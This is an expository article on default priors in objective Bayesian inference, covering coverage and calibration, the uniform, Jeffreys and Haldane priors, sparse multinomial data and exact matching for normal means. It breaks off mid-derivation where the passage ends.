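# Default priors in objective Bayesian inference and how far their posteriors can be trusted

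## Default priors and what it means for a posterior to be valid

Bayesian inference represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity by a probability distribution and uses Bayes's theorem to update that distribution with data. The theorem combines a statistical model, which gives the probability of each possible data set for each possible value of the quantity, with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each value before seeing the data. The result is the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each value given the data.

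Scientists often have a model but no prior. Objective Bayesian statisticians then derive one by a formal rule, usually from the model alone. People interpret the resulting posterior like any other, as the probability that a drug works or that a mass lies below some limit. Statisticians have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether this interpretation is justified.

### A test with a known disease rate

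Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. A test for it is positive in 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. A patient tests positive, and the doctor wants to know the probability that this patient has the disease.

The unknown quantity, or parameter, is the patient's state: ill or healthy. The two rates of positive results make up the model. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result as a function of the parameter, here 0.9 for "ill" and 0.1 for "healthy". The prior is the clinic's disease rate. Bayes's theorem multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by the total:

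Pr(ill | positive) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of those test positive. Another 90 positive tests come from the 900 healthy patients. So half of the 180 patients who test positive are ill.

Now suppose that the clinic has just opened and nobody knows the disease rate. The likelihood is unchanged, so a positive result still multiplies the odds of illness by nine, but the doctor has no starting odds to multiply. A disease rate of 1% would give a posterior probability of 8%, and a rate of 50% would give 90%. The doctor cannot tell from the test result which rate is right. If she starts from even odds because the patient is either ill or healthy, she will announce 90%. But if the true rate is 10%, only half of the patients who are told 90% are ill.

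### Genuine, default and improper priors

The clinic's disease rate is a genuine prior because it describes real information, here the known population the patient came from. *A 250-Year Argument* (Efron, 2013) gives another example. A physicist expecting twin boys asked how likely they were to be identical. The doctor had said that a third of twin births are identical, which gives prior odds of 1:2. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins are the same sex half the time, so the sonogram showing two boys doubled the odds to even. Efron remarks that Bayes's rule would cause no controversy with priors like this one. However, scientists like new questions, where they have little experience to draw on.

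A default prior is one that a statistician chooses by a formal rule because no real prior information is available. It is also called an "objective", "non-informative", "reference" or "conventional" prior. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, defends the word "objective" partly because it carries weight outside statistics, but concedes that no data analysis is truly objective. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, call most attempts at a formal definition of objectivity misguided. They think the best anyone can do is find priors that carry little information in some sense and perform well, and then agree as a profession to use them. Default priors are common. Efron, who edited a journal of applied statistics, estimated that perhaps a quarter of its papers used Bayes's theorem and that most of these did not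 start from genuine prior information.

Many default priors are improper, meaning their total mass is infinite. The simplest is a constant over the whole real line. It gives the interval from 0 to 2 twice as much weight as the one from 0 to 1, but it cannot assign a probability to either because it has no finite total to divide by.

### How an improper prior can give a proper posterior

For a parameter θ with prior density π(θ), and data x with likelihood p(x | θ), the posterior density is

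π(θ | x) = p(x | θ) π(θ) / ∫ p(x | θ) π(θ) dθ

Bayes's theorem applies to probability distributions, so it does not cover an improper prior π. Its formula still gives a proper posterior, with total probability 1, whenever the integral in the denominator is finite. For example, a single measurement x of a true value θ might have normal error with standard deviation 1. The likelihood is then a bell curve in θ, centered at x, with area 1. If the prior for θ is constant, the posterior is that same curve.

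The integral can also diverge. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, describe a model in which each observation comes, with equal chance, from a normal distribution centred at θ or from one centred at zero. Because the observations could all have come from the one centred at zero, the likelihood stays above a fixed positive number however far θ is from zero, and under a constant prior the integral is infinite. Cutting the prior off at some large value makes the integral finite, but the posterior then depends heavily on the cutoff.

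A finite integral makes the formula computable, but using the formula still needs a justification. Berger, Bernardo and Sun observe that real parameters have bounds, usually wide ones that nobody can state exactly. They take a sequence of bounded ranges that grows to fill the whole parameter space. On each range, they truncate the improper prior and rescale it to total 1, so Bayes's theorem applies. As the ranges grow, the posteriors from these proper priors converge to the posterior from the formula.

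They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of two densities. In the proof, this divergence equals minus the logarithm of the share of the formula's posterior that lies inside the range. That share tends to 1, so the divergence tends to 0. In the single-measurement example with x = 0, the divergence is 0.047 for a range from −2 to 2 and 0.00006 for a range from −4 to 4.

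This convergence holds for each data set separately, which is too weak. The 2009 paper shows why with an example from Fraser, Monette and Ng. Let θ be a positive whole number, and let x be, with equal probability, half of θ (rounded down), 2θ or 2θ + 1. If θ is 10, then x is 5, 20 or 21. If every positive whole number has the same prior weight, the values of θ that remain possible after observing x are 2x, 2x + 1 and half of x (rounded down), each with posterior probability 1/3. The pair {2x, 2x + 1} therefore has posterior probability 2/3. Yet the pair contains the true value only when x is half of θ (rounded down), which has probability 1/3 for any θ above 1.

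The source of the discrepancy becomes clear when θ is bounded. If θ is equally likely to be any whole number up to some large N, then x exceeds N/2 in about half of all cases. For those values of x, both 2x and 2x + 1 are out of range, so the pair has posterior probability zero instead of 2/3. Raising N moves the discrepancy to larger values of x but does not make it rarer.

Berger and colleagues therefore add the condition that the divergence must vanish when averaged over data sets, and they call priors that meet it permissible. The constant prior fails this condition here. A prior proportional to 1/θ meets it and also produces sets that contain the true value at the stated rate. In a later handbook chapter, the same three statisticians omit the condition and treat a finite integral as sufficient justification. The whole-number example makes that hard to accept.

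### Credible sets, confidence sets and coverage

A credible set is a set of parameter values with a stated posterior probability, often 95%. The data are fixed, and the probability concerns the parameter. For a confidence set, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in the 1930s, the parameter is fixed but unknown, and the probability concerns the data that the model might produce. The coverage of a procedure at a given parameter value is the proportion of repeated data sets for which the procedure's set contains that value. A 95% confidence procedure has coverage of at least 95% at every parameter value. Reid, in *Distributions for Parameters*, compares the confidence level to a warranty from the statistician, because it describes the procedure rather than the particular interval.

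Any rule that turns data into sets has a coverage, so a statistician can compute it for credible sets too. Berger did this for a harder version of the clinic's problem. Douglas Mossman, a psychiatrist, wanted an interval for the probability of disease after a positive test when the rates of disease, true positives and false positives were all unknown and each had to be estimated from a sample of patients. Berger proposed a default prior for each rate. The procedure draws 10,000 sets of rates from the posteriors, computes the probability of disease for each set, and cuts off the top and bottom 2.5% of these probabilities to get the interval.

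In simulations with samples of 20 and three settings of the true rates, these 95% intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time. Three classical methods missed it between 0.2% and 5.3% of the time, and their intervals were longer on average. These results are good evidence for this prior in this model at those settings.

Coverage has its own weakness, since it averages over data sets that did not occur. The handbook chapter by Berger and colleagues gives an example in which two observations each equal θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. If the observations differ, the rule is to report their midpoint as the value of θ; if they agree, it is to report the common value minus 1. This rule has 75% coverage. But the midpoint is certain to be θ when the observations differ, and the reported value has only a 50% chance of being θ when they agree. A constant prior gives posterior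 probabilities of 100% and 50% in these two cases, which are plainly the figures a user of the data would want.

### Three things "valid" can mean

People who call a posterior valid may have any of three properties in mind.

A posterior can be valid as a coherent update, meaning that it is what someone's prior beliefs ought to become once the data arrive. "Coherent" means, roughly, that the person's probabilities follow the rules of probability, so nobody can use them to construct a set of bets that the person is sure to lose. Martin (2026) notes in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* that posterior probabilities are the unique coherent updates when the prior is genuine. With a default prior there are no beliefs to update, so this interpretation of the posterior doesn't apply.

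**Calibration on average.** Suppose that in each of a long series of problems, a parameter value is drawn from some population and data are then generated from the model. Posterior probabilities are calibrated on average if 95% credible sets contain the parameter value in 95% of these problems. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, call a version of this property Bayesian validity and show that a correct prior guarantees it. In outline, the proof groups the problems by their data. If the prior matches the population, the parameter values within each group follow the posterior, so 95% of them lie in that group's credible set. Since this holds for every group, it holds for the whole series.

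If the prior does not match the population, the values in each group follow some other distribution, and the proof fails at that step. For example, the doctor who started from even odds told patients they had a 90% chance of being ill, when only half of them were.

**Calibration at every parameter value** requires the 95% set to have at least 95% coverage whatever the true value is. Liu, Williams and Hannig call their version frequentist validity. It implies calibration on average for every possible population, because coverages that are all at least 95% must average at least 95%. They therefore recommend it to anyone who uses Bayesian methods without real prior information.

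Even when the prior describes a real population, a 95% credible interval need not have 95% coverage at every value of the parameter. Suppose that θ comes from a normal population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that x measures θ with normal error of standard deviation 1. The 95% credible interval is x/2 ± 1.39. Averaged over the population, it contains θ exactly 95% of the time, but its coverage is 99.4% at θ = 0, 78% at θ = 2 and 41% at θ = 3. The low coverage at extreme values matters little if θ really comes from this population, where less than 0.3% of values are more than 3 from 0, but it matters a great deal if the population was made up, because then such values may not be rare.

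A default prior guarantees none of these properties. As Reid observes, if one prior always ensured calibration, the debate would have ended long ago. A default prior may still give intervals with good coverage. For a single normal measurement with a constant prior, the 95% credible interval, x ± 1.96, has coverage of exactly 95% at every θ. In the whole-number example, the coverage was half the stated probability. Coverage depends on the model, the prior and the question, so a statistician has to derive or simulate it each time.

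Even exact intervals do not validate the whole posterior. *Inferential Models* (2026) points out that a good interval from a flat prior does not make the flat density an objective probability distribution, or guarantee that other probabilities computed from it are trustworthy. A posterior can have well-calibrated intervals and still, in most data sets, give high probability to a particular false hypothesis. This failing is known as false confidence.

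Liu, Williams and Hannig list the usual defences of default priors and find each limited. Some priors have a good record, but the best one varies from model to model. The influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but this helps little in a small study. Analysts can also try several priors to see whether the conclusion changes, but in practice they try a short, arbitrary list, and some sufficiently perverse prior will overturn almost any result. Liu and colleagues would instead adjust the credible sets until the coverage is right.

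### From inverse probability to reference priors

Thomas Bayes died in 1761, and his friend Richard Price submitted the essay behind Bayes's theorem, which was published in 1763. The essay gave a uniform prior to the unknown probability of an event. Later writers often took this to mean that ignorance makes all values equally likely. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, finds a different argument in the essay, based on an analogy with a billiard table and on the distribution of the number of successes.

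Pierre Simon Laplace reached the method independently in 1774, argued openly for the uniform prior, and later applied constant priors to many kinds of statistical problems. Augustus de Morgan called the approach inverse probability because it involves reasoning backwards from data to causes.

It dominated statistical practice into the 1920s, although critics had found its main flaw well before then. The physiologist Johannes von Kries pointed out that a prior that is uniform for a substance's specific weight is not uniform for its specific volume, even though ignorance of one is ignorance of the other. George Boole and John Venn also objected. In Fienberg's account, working statisticians carried on largely because nobody had a systematic alternative.

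Ronald Fisher learned inverse probability at school and, by his own admission, relied on it in his first paper, in 1912. By the early 1920s he was its fiercest opponent, and in 1930 he wrote that a succession of sound writers had thought the doctrine "fundamentally false and devoid of foundation". According to *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference* (2022), however, he objected to using uniform priors to represent ignorance, but accepted priors that summarise real knowledge. Fisher's methods and Neyman's confidence intervals then took over most of applied statistics.

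Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, revived the older programme with a rule whose results do not depend on the scale chosen for the parameter. This answered von Kries's complaint. From the 1950s a separate school, in which Leonard Savage was prominent, treated the prior as a statement of personal belief and did not need default rules. In 1979 José Bernardo returned to the search for defaults with reference priors, which maximise the information the data are expected to add about a chosen parameter.

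In 2013 Efron still called the use of Bayes's theorem without prior information "perhaps the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference". *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) explains that a solution would have to provide a distribution for the parameter with a guarantee of reliability. The guarantee is the hard part, because without that requirement any distribution that depends on the data would qualify.

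## An unknown proportion: uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors

The oldest problem in objective Bayesian inference is still one of the most common. Each trial succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability θ, and x of n independent trials succeed. The quantity θ might be the share of faulty parts from a factory or the chance that a treatment works. The number of successes has a binomial distribution:

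p(x | θ) = C(n, x) θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of orders in which x successes can occur in n trials. People rarely dispute this model, so they argue almost entirely about the prior.

### The rule of succession

The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities that no evidence distinguishes, so each face of an ordinary die has a probability of 1/6. John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921; earlier writers called it the principle of insufficient reason. Laplace extended the principle to continuous quantities. For an unknown proportion θ, it gives the uniform prior π(θ) = 1 for every θ between 0 and 1.

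The probability that the next trial succeeds is then the posterior mean of θ. A standard integral gives it:

∫ θ^a (1 − θ)^b dθ = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

Pr(next success | x) = ∫ θ^(x+1) (1 − θ)^(n−x) dθ / ∫ θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x) dθ = (x + 1) / (n + 2)

Under a uniform prior, the posterior mean after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the observed data. It gives 1/2 before any trials. After 5 successes in 30 trials it gives 6/32, or 0.188, compared with an observed proportion of 0.167.

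The beta distribution Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the data are x successes in n trials, the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), so a and b act as imaginary successes and failures added to the real ones. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

### Uniform in which quantity?

Even with a die, the principle of indifference depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If the list is "six" and "not six", the principle gives a six a probability of 1/2. The symmetry of the die shows which list is right, but continuous quantities often have no such symmetry.

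The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 cm is 1/2. Such a cube has a face area of at most 1 cm², and areas range up to 4 cm², so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Volumes range up to 8 cm³, and if all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. The three descriptions contain the same information, and the principle of indifference cannot be used to choose between them.

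A proportion has the same problem. Let φ = θ², the probability that two trials in a row both succeed. A density changes from one variable to another by the rule

π(θ) = π(φ) |dφ/dθ|

so a uniform prior for φ becomes the prior 2θ for θ. This is Beta(2, 1), and with 5 successes in 30 it gives a posterior mean of 7/33, or 0.212, instead of 0.188.

### Attempts to save the principle

Laplace knew that the choice of description mattered. According to the handbook chapter by Berger and colleagues, he argued that one should describe the problem so that the different values really are equally likely. This is sound advice, but following it requires knowledge about the values, and the principle was meant for cases where we have no such knowledge.

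Bayes's own argument partly avoids the difficulty because it starts from the count of successes, which doesn't change when θ is relabelled as θ². He assumed that, before any data, all counts from 0 to n should be equally likely. The uniform prior meets this condition, since it gives x successes in n trials a probability of C(n, x) x! (n − x)! / (n + 1)!, which equals 1/(n + 1) for every x. If the condition holds for every n, the prior must be uniform, because the probability of n successes in n trials is the average of θ^n, and only the uniform distribution has averages of 1/(n + 1) for all n.

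However, one can also be indifferent between sequences of outcomes. With two possible outcomes per trial, n trials have 2^n possible sequences, and if all are equally likely, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/2 whatever happened before. Someone with this prior would learn nothing from the data about later trials. Indifference between the possible numbers of successes does allow learning, but ignorance alone is no reason to choose it over indifference between sequences.

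The physicist Edwin Jaynes applied indifference to equivalent problems instead of to possible values. If nothing in a problem fixes the unit of length, people working in centimetres and in inches face the same problem and should use the same prior. Their prior density must be proportional to 1/length, which is equivalent to a density for volume proportional to 1/volume. For cubes with sides between 1 and 2 cm, the probability that the side is below 1.5 cm is then 0.585, whether calculated from length or from volume. But van Fraassen's cubes have no minimum size, so the density has infinite mass near zero and gives no answer. Knowing that the maximum is 2 cm also makes it unclear whether the problem is still the same in every unit.

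### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

Jeffreys's rule for making the prior independent of the description uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can be expected to pick out the parameter. It is the expected curvature of the log likelihood:

I(θ) = E[ −d²/dθ² log p(x | θ) ]

For the binomial, the log likelihood is x log θ + (n − x) log(1 − θ) plus a constant. Differentiating twice and changing the sign gives x/θ² + (n − x)/(1 − θ)². The expected value of x is nθ, so

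I(θ) = n/θ + n/(1 − θ) = n / [θ(1 − θ)]

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which gives θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2), or Beta(1/2, 1/2). It adds half a success and half a failure to the observed counts. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does because data determine extreme proportions more precisely. With 100 trials, the standard error of the observed proportion is 0.05 when θ is 0.5 but only 0.01 when θ is 0.01. The Jeffreys prior gives roughly equal weight to intervals of θ that are the same number of standard errors wide.

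To prove that the rule doesn't depend on the description, let φ be any smooth one-to-one function of θ, and write ℓ for the log likelihood. The chain rule gives

d²ℓ/dφ² = (d²ℓ/dθ²)(dθ/dφ)² + (dℓ/dθ)(d²θ/dφ²)

The expected value of dℓ/dθ is zero. In the binomial case it is nθ/θ − n(1 − θ)/(1 − θ). The last term therefore disappears on average, which leaves I(φ) = I(θ)(dθ/dφ)². Taking square roots,

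√I(φ) = √I(θ) |dθ/dφ|

This is the rule for changing variables in a density, so a statistician who applies Jeffreys's rule to φ gets the same prior as one who applies it to θ and then converts the result to φ.

The Jeffreys prior for a proportion θ is flat under the parameterization ψ = (2/π) arcsin √θ. For 5 successes in 30 trials, it gives a posterior mean of 5.5/31, or 0.177, against 0.188 from the uniform prior. Berger and colleagues report both values correctly, but the denominators in their accompanying formulas are wrong and should be n + 2 for the uniform prior and n + 1 for the Jeffreys prior. They call the difference between the means negligible because the posterior standard deviation is about 0.07, but they find it unappealing that an arbitrary choice of parameterization should matter at all.

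Under Jeffreys's rule, the prior depends on the plan of the experiment, because Fisher information is an average over data that might have occurred. Suppose the experimenter had decided to continue until the fifth success, and this happened on trial 30. The likelihood is still proportional to θ^5 (1 − θ)^25, but the Fisher information is now 5/[θ²(1 − θ)]. The prior is therefore θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^(−1/2), and the posterior mean falls to 5/30.5, or 0.164. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, counts this against the rule because it violates the principle that inferences should depend on the data only through the likelihood.

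Jeffreys's rule cannot settle the cube problem because its prior depends on how the cube is measured, and without a measurement there is no Fisher information. If an instrument measures side lengths with a constant normal error, the rule gives a uniform prior on length. If it measures volumes with a constant normal error, the prior is uniform on volume. The answer to the question about side length, before any measurement is taken, is 1/2 with the first instrument and 1/8 with the second. The rule makes the prior independent of how the parameter is expressed by tying it to the experiment, which is hard to defend if the prior is meant to describe what someone knows about cubes.

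### Haldane's prior

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's prior adds no imaginary trials. It is the limit of Beta(a, a) as a goes to zero, with density proportional to θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^(−1). It is uniform in the log odds, log[θ/(1 − θ)]. The posterior is Beta(x, n − x), whose mean is the observed proportion, 5/30 in the example.

The Haldane prior has infinite mass near 0 and near 1, although it may look like the purest way to let the data decide. Its posterior is proper only after at least one success and one failure. If every trial has succeeded, for example, the likelihood does not cancel the infinite mass near 1. Bernard calls the prior too "data-glued" because a single success in effect makes it certain that θ is 1.

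### No failures in 1,000 tests

With 5 successes in 30 trials, the choice among these priors makes little practical difference. It matters much more when the event has never occurred, which is common in safety testing. Suppose engineers test a system 1,000 times without a failure, and let θ now be the failure rate. Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ exceeds u is (1 − u)^1001. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0030.

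| Prior | Posterior | 95% upper bound | Probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Failure-free tests needed to make that probability 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 1001) | 0.0030 | 63% | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys | Beta(1/2, 1000.5) | 0.0019 | 84% | about 1,920 |
| Haldane | improper | none | none | none |

Switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior therefore reduces the number of tests needed by more than 1,000. This is because the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to very low failure rates before testing begins, without any evidence from the system to support it. The prior probability of a rate below 1 in 1,000 is 2% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.1% under the uniform prior.

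Cutting off Haldane's prior near zero doesn't help, because the upper bound then depends on the cutoff. The bound is about 0.0008 if the lowest allowed rate is one in a million, and about 0.0004 if that rate is one in a billion.

Coverage is one way to judge the bounds. A system with a true failure rate of 0.002 has a 13.5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Whenever it does, the Jeffreys 95% bound falls below the true rate, so at this rate the bound fails for 13.5% of data sets instead of 5%. The classical confidence bound solves (1 − u)^1000 = 0.05, which gives 0.0030, and the uniform prior gives almost the same bound here. Someone who wants to claim that a system is safe, without real information about similar systems, should prefer 0.0030. Even this bound is valid only if the tests are independent and represent the conditions of use.

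The uniform prior does well here because it puts much of its weight on high failure rates, which makes its upper bounds cautious but its lower bounds unreliable. After one failure in 1,000 tests, its 95% lower bound is 0.00036. A system with a true failure rate of 0.0003 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tests, and whenever it does, the lower bound is above the true rate. A regulator checking that a failure rate is low and a critic trying to show that it is high would therefore need different priors to get reliable bounds.

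### How often the intervals contain the true proportion

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of many intervals. The textbook 95% interval, the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, has poor and erratic coverage. With 100 trials, its coverage is 95.2% at a true proportion of 0.106 and 91.1% at 0.107. At a true proportion of 0.005, its coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592.

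These jumps occur because x must be a whole number. When the true proportion moves past the end of the interval for some x, coverage falls at once by the whole probability of that x. So no ordinary interval for a proportion can have exactly 95% coverage for every true proportion. The Clopper–Pearson interval always has at least 95% coverage, but it is often much wider than necessary.

For 40 or fewer trials, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Jeffreys interval or the Wilson interval, a classical interval based on a better normal approximation. The coverage of the Jeffreys interval, averaged evenly over all true proportions, is very close to the stated level even in small samples. An even average corresponds to a uniform population of proportions, and no theorem guarantees that the Jeffreys prior will be calibrated for that population.

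Coverage falls below its average in narrow ranges of the true proportion near 0 and 1. With 10 trials and no successes, the upper limit of the Jeffreys interval is 0.217. If the true proportion is 0.22, this result has a probability of 8.3%. The interval also misses 0.22 when there are five or more successes, so coverage there is only 87%. Brown and colleagues say that the limit for zero successes is too small, and replace it with the value u for which (1 − u)^n = 0.025. For 10 trials this is 0.308, which raises coverage at 0.22 to 95%. The repair is sensible, but the new limit comes from the confidence calculation rather than the Jeffreys posterior.

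*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) is a more recent comparison, made for tests of language models, which may have only a few dozen questions. It compares the textbook interval with others, including credible intervals from a uniform prior. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random, simulated 200 data sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. The textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. That interval also shrinks to a single point when a model gets every question right. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals stayed close to the stated level at every size.

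This result was guaranteed for the Bayesian intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution, which is also the prior behind the intervals. Liu, Williams and Hannig showed that a prior that matches the population ensures calibration on average. The main experiments on clustered questions, pairs of models and other measures of performance have the same design. They show that the textbook interval fails and that the Bayesian software works, but they cannot show that a uniform prior suits real language models. The Wilson interval's good performance is more informative because the design did not guarantee it.

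An appendix provides a fairer test, with true accuracies drawn from narrower distributions or fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. With the narrower distributions, the uniform prior's intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded as questions were added. At fixed accuracies, coverage can be too high or too low. With 10 questions, the 95% credible interval has 97.9% coverage when the true accuracy is 0.5 and 91.4% when it is 0.95.

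The equal-tailed interval is least reliable for very accurate models. If a model answers all of 100 questions correctly, the interval runs from 0.964 to 0.99975. Lower scores give lower intervals, so the interval never contains a true accuracy of 0.9999. Extending the interval to 1 after a perfect score removes this problem.

### Three observations in 1,000 categories

When trials have more than two possible outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta distribution, and its parameters again act as imaginary counts. With m categories, the uniform prior adds 1 to the count in every category and the Jeffreys prior adds 1/2.

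The Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary observation to each category, which can outweigh the data when there are many categories. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, consider 1,000 categories and three observations, two in category 240 and one in category 876. Here the Jeffreys prior adds 500 imaginary observations. The posterior means for the two observed categories are 2.5/503 and 1.5/503, so together they get a probability of 0.8%, and the 998 empty categories share the rest. The uniform prior is worse, giving the observed categories only 0.5%. The Haldane prior gives an improper posterior because some categories are empty.

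One could treat each category as a separate problem with two outcomes, "in this category" and "not in it". The reference prior for that problem gives a posterior mean of (x + 1/2)/(n + 1), which is 0.625 for category 240 and 0.125 for each empty category. Each estimate may be reasonable alone, but the estimates for all 1,000 categories add up to about 126 instead of 1.

Berger and colleagues therefore look for a single Dirichlet prior whose answers are as close as possible, on average, to the separate ones. The best choice adds roughly 1/m to each category, so the whole prior counts as one observation. Category 240 then gets a probability of about 0.5, category 876 gets 0.25, and each empty category gets 1/4,000. Another option is to treat the amount added as unknown and give it its own reference prior, which the data then update.

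Berger and colleagues call the 1/m prior's answers sensible, which is true if a few categories account for most outcomes. If all 1,000 categories are equally likely, however, the three observations will nearly always fall in different ones. The 1/m prior then gives those three categories a total probability of 75%, when the truth is 0.3%. The Jeffreys prior gives them 0.9%. So the 1/m prior also makes a strong assumption, that the table is sparse. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) describes the task as finding an ad hoc prior for sparse data, and says that some guidance is unavoidable in choosing it.

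### The imprecise Dirichlet model

All of these priors require someone to fix the list of categories first. The statistician Peter Walley thought this was a mistake when nobody knows what the categories are. His main example, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, is a bag of coloured marbles with unknown contents. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the next marble is red is 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 2/10 if they are red, green, blue and other.

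Walley's model replaces the single prior with a set. It fixes the total number of imaginary observations, s, and includes every Dirichlet prior that divides this total among the categories. Bayes's theorem updates each prior in the set separately. If a of n draws were red, the posterior probabilities of red on the next draw range from

a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s)

The lower value comes from assigning none of the imaginary observations to red, and the upper value from assigning all of them to red. Neither formula includes the number of categories. With s = 2, the probability of red is between 0.125 and 0.375, which are the figures Lee reproduces in the documentation of a software package for imprecise probability.

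The probability of red ranges from 0 to 1 before any draws, and from 0.495 to 0.505 after 100 red marbles in 200 draws. A single symmetric prior on red and not red gives 1/2 in both cases. Bernard considers it a basic weakness of default priors that they cannot distinguish ignorance from evidence of balance. In the sparse table, s = 1 gives categories 240 and 876 a combined probability of at least 0.75.

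With two categories and s = 1, the extreme posteriors are Beta(x, n − x + 1) and Beta(x + 1, n − x), the same distributions from which Brown and colleagues compute the ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval. An interval that takes its lower limit from the first and its upper limit from the second therefore has at least the stated coverage at every true proportion, which no single prior in this section achieves.

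The analyst still has to choose s. As s approaches zero, the model approaches Haldane's prior. For any given amount of data, the range widens towards 0 to 1 as s grows. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0030 with s = 1 and 0.0047 with s = 2.

The model also fails if observers may sometimes record the wrong colour. The set includes priors under which every marble is almost certainly red. A single blue marble normally rules this out, but if the record might be mistaken, then under such a prior every blue marble recorded could be an error. The range of probabilities for the next draw then remains 0 to 1 however many marbles are drawn, even if mistakes are very rare.

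## The mean of a normal distribution: when default posteriors are exactly calibrated

For the mean of a normal distribution, a default prior can give credible bounds with exact coverage at every true value. No prior does this for an unknown proportion, because a count of successes takes only whole-number values, while normal measurements vary continuously.

### Known variance

Suppose that n independent measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ. Under a flat prior, the posterior for μ is normal, centred at the sample average x̄, with standard deviation σ/√n. Let z_α be the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α, so that z_0.95 is 1.645. The upper credible bound for μ and its coverage are

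μ_α = x̄ + z_α σ/√n

Pr(μ ≤ μ_α | μ) = Pr(√n(x̄ − μ)/σ ≥ −z_α | μ) = α

This holds for every μ and every α, which is what Berger and colleagues mean by exact matching.

Exact calibration doesn't require normally distributed errors. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, gives a skewed example in which a measurement y is the true value θ plus an error that falls below e with probability exp(−exp(−e)). Under a flat prior, the posterior probability that θ exceeds some value t is exp(−exp(−(y − t))). This is also the probability that a new measurement would fall below y if the true value were t. The two agree because the error has the same distribution whatever the true value is. Statisticians call a model with this property a location model.

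### Lindley's condition

In 1958 Dennis Lindley studied problems with one continuous measurement and one parameter. He proved that the posterior and confidence distributions agree for all data only if relabelling the measurement and the parameter can turn the problem into a location model.

To see why, let F(y; θ) be the probability of a measurement at or below y, and suppose that it falls as θ rises. A confidence distribution uses F(y; θ) as the confidence that the parameter exceeds θ, so its density is −∂F/∂θ. The posterior density is π(θ) (∂F/∂y) / m(y), where m(y) is the constant that makes the total 1. If the two are equal for every y and θ, then

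−(∂F/∂θ) / (∂F/∂y) = π(θ) / m(y)

The left side is dy/dθ, the rate at which a fixed quantile of the measurement moves as θ increases, so the equation becomes m(y) dy = π(θ) dθ. Let M and Π be the integrals of m and π. Then M(y) − Π(θ) stays constant along each quantile. M(y) therefore measures Π(θ) with an error whose distribution is the same for every θ, and the prior is flat in Π(θ).

Component lifetimes with an exponential distribution meet the condition. Each lifetime is the mean lifetime θ multiplied by a random factor, so its logarithm is log θ plus an error. A flat prior for log θ, which is equivalent to a prior proportional to 1/θ for θ, gives exact bounds. The same prior gives exact bounds for measurements distributed uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. Jeffreys's rule gives no prior in that model because the range of the data depends on θ and the Fisher information is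 undefined.

Welch and Peers (1963), in *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, extended the result to samples that no single number can summarise. In a location model, the differences between observations carry no information about θ. A flat prior gives bounds with exact coverage among samples with the same differences, and therefore across all samples.

Lindley took the disagreement in other models as a fault in the confidence argument, while Fraser considers it equally a fault in the Bayesian argument. Robert (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, replies that credible intervals were never claimed to have correct coverage and that the agreement in location models is a coincidence. But the derivation shows that the agreement occurs because the prior weights the parameter by how fast the data respond to it.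 This weighting depends on the measurement, whether or not anyone is ignorant of θ.

### Unknown variance

When σ is also unknown, Jeffreys's general rule makes the prior for (μ, σ) proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which gives 1/σ². Jeffreys disliked this result and recommended treating the parameters separately, with a flat prior for μ and 1/σ for σ. Their product, 1/σ, is the independence prior.

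Both belong to the family 1/σ^k. Let S be the usual sample standard deviation, with divisor n − 1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and integrating over σ gives

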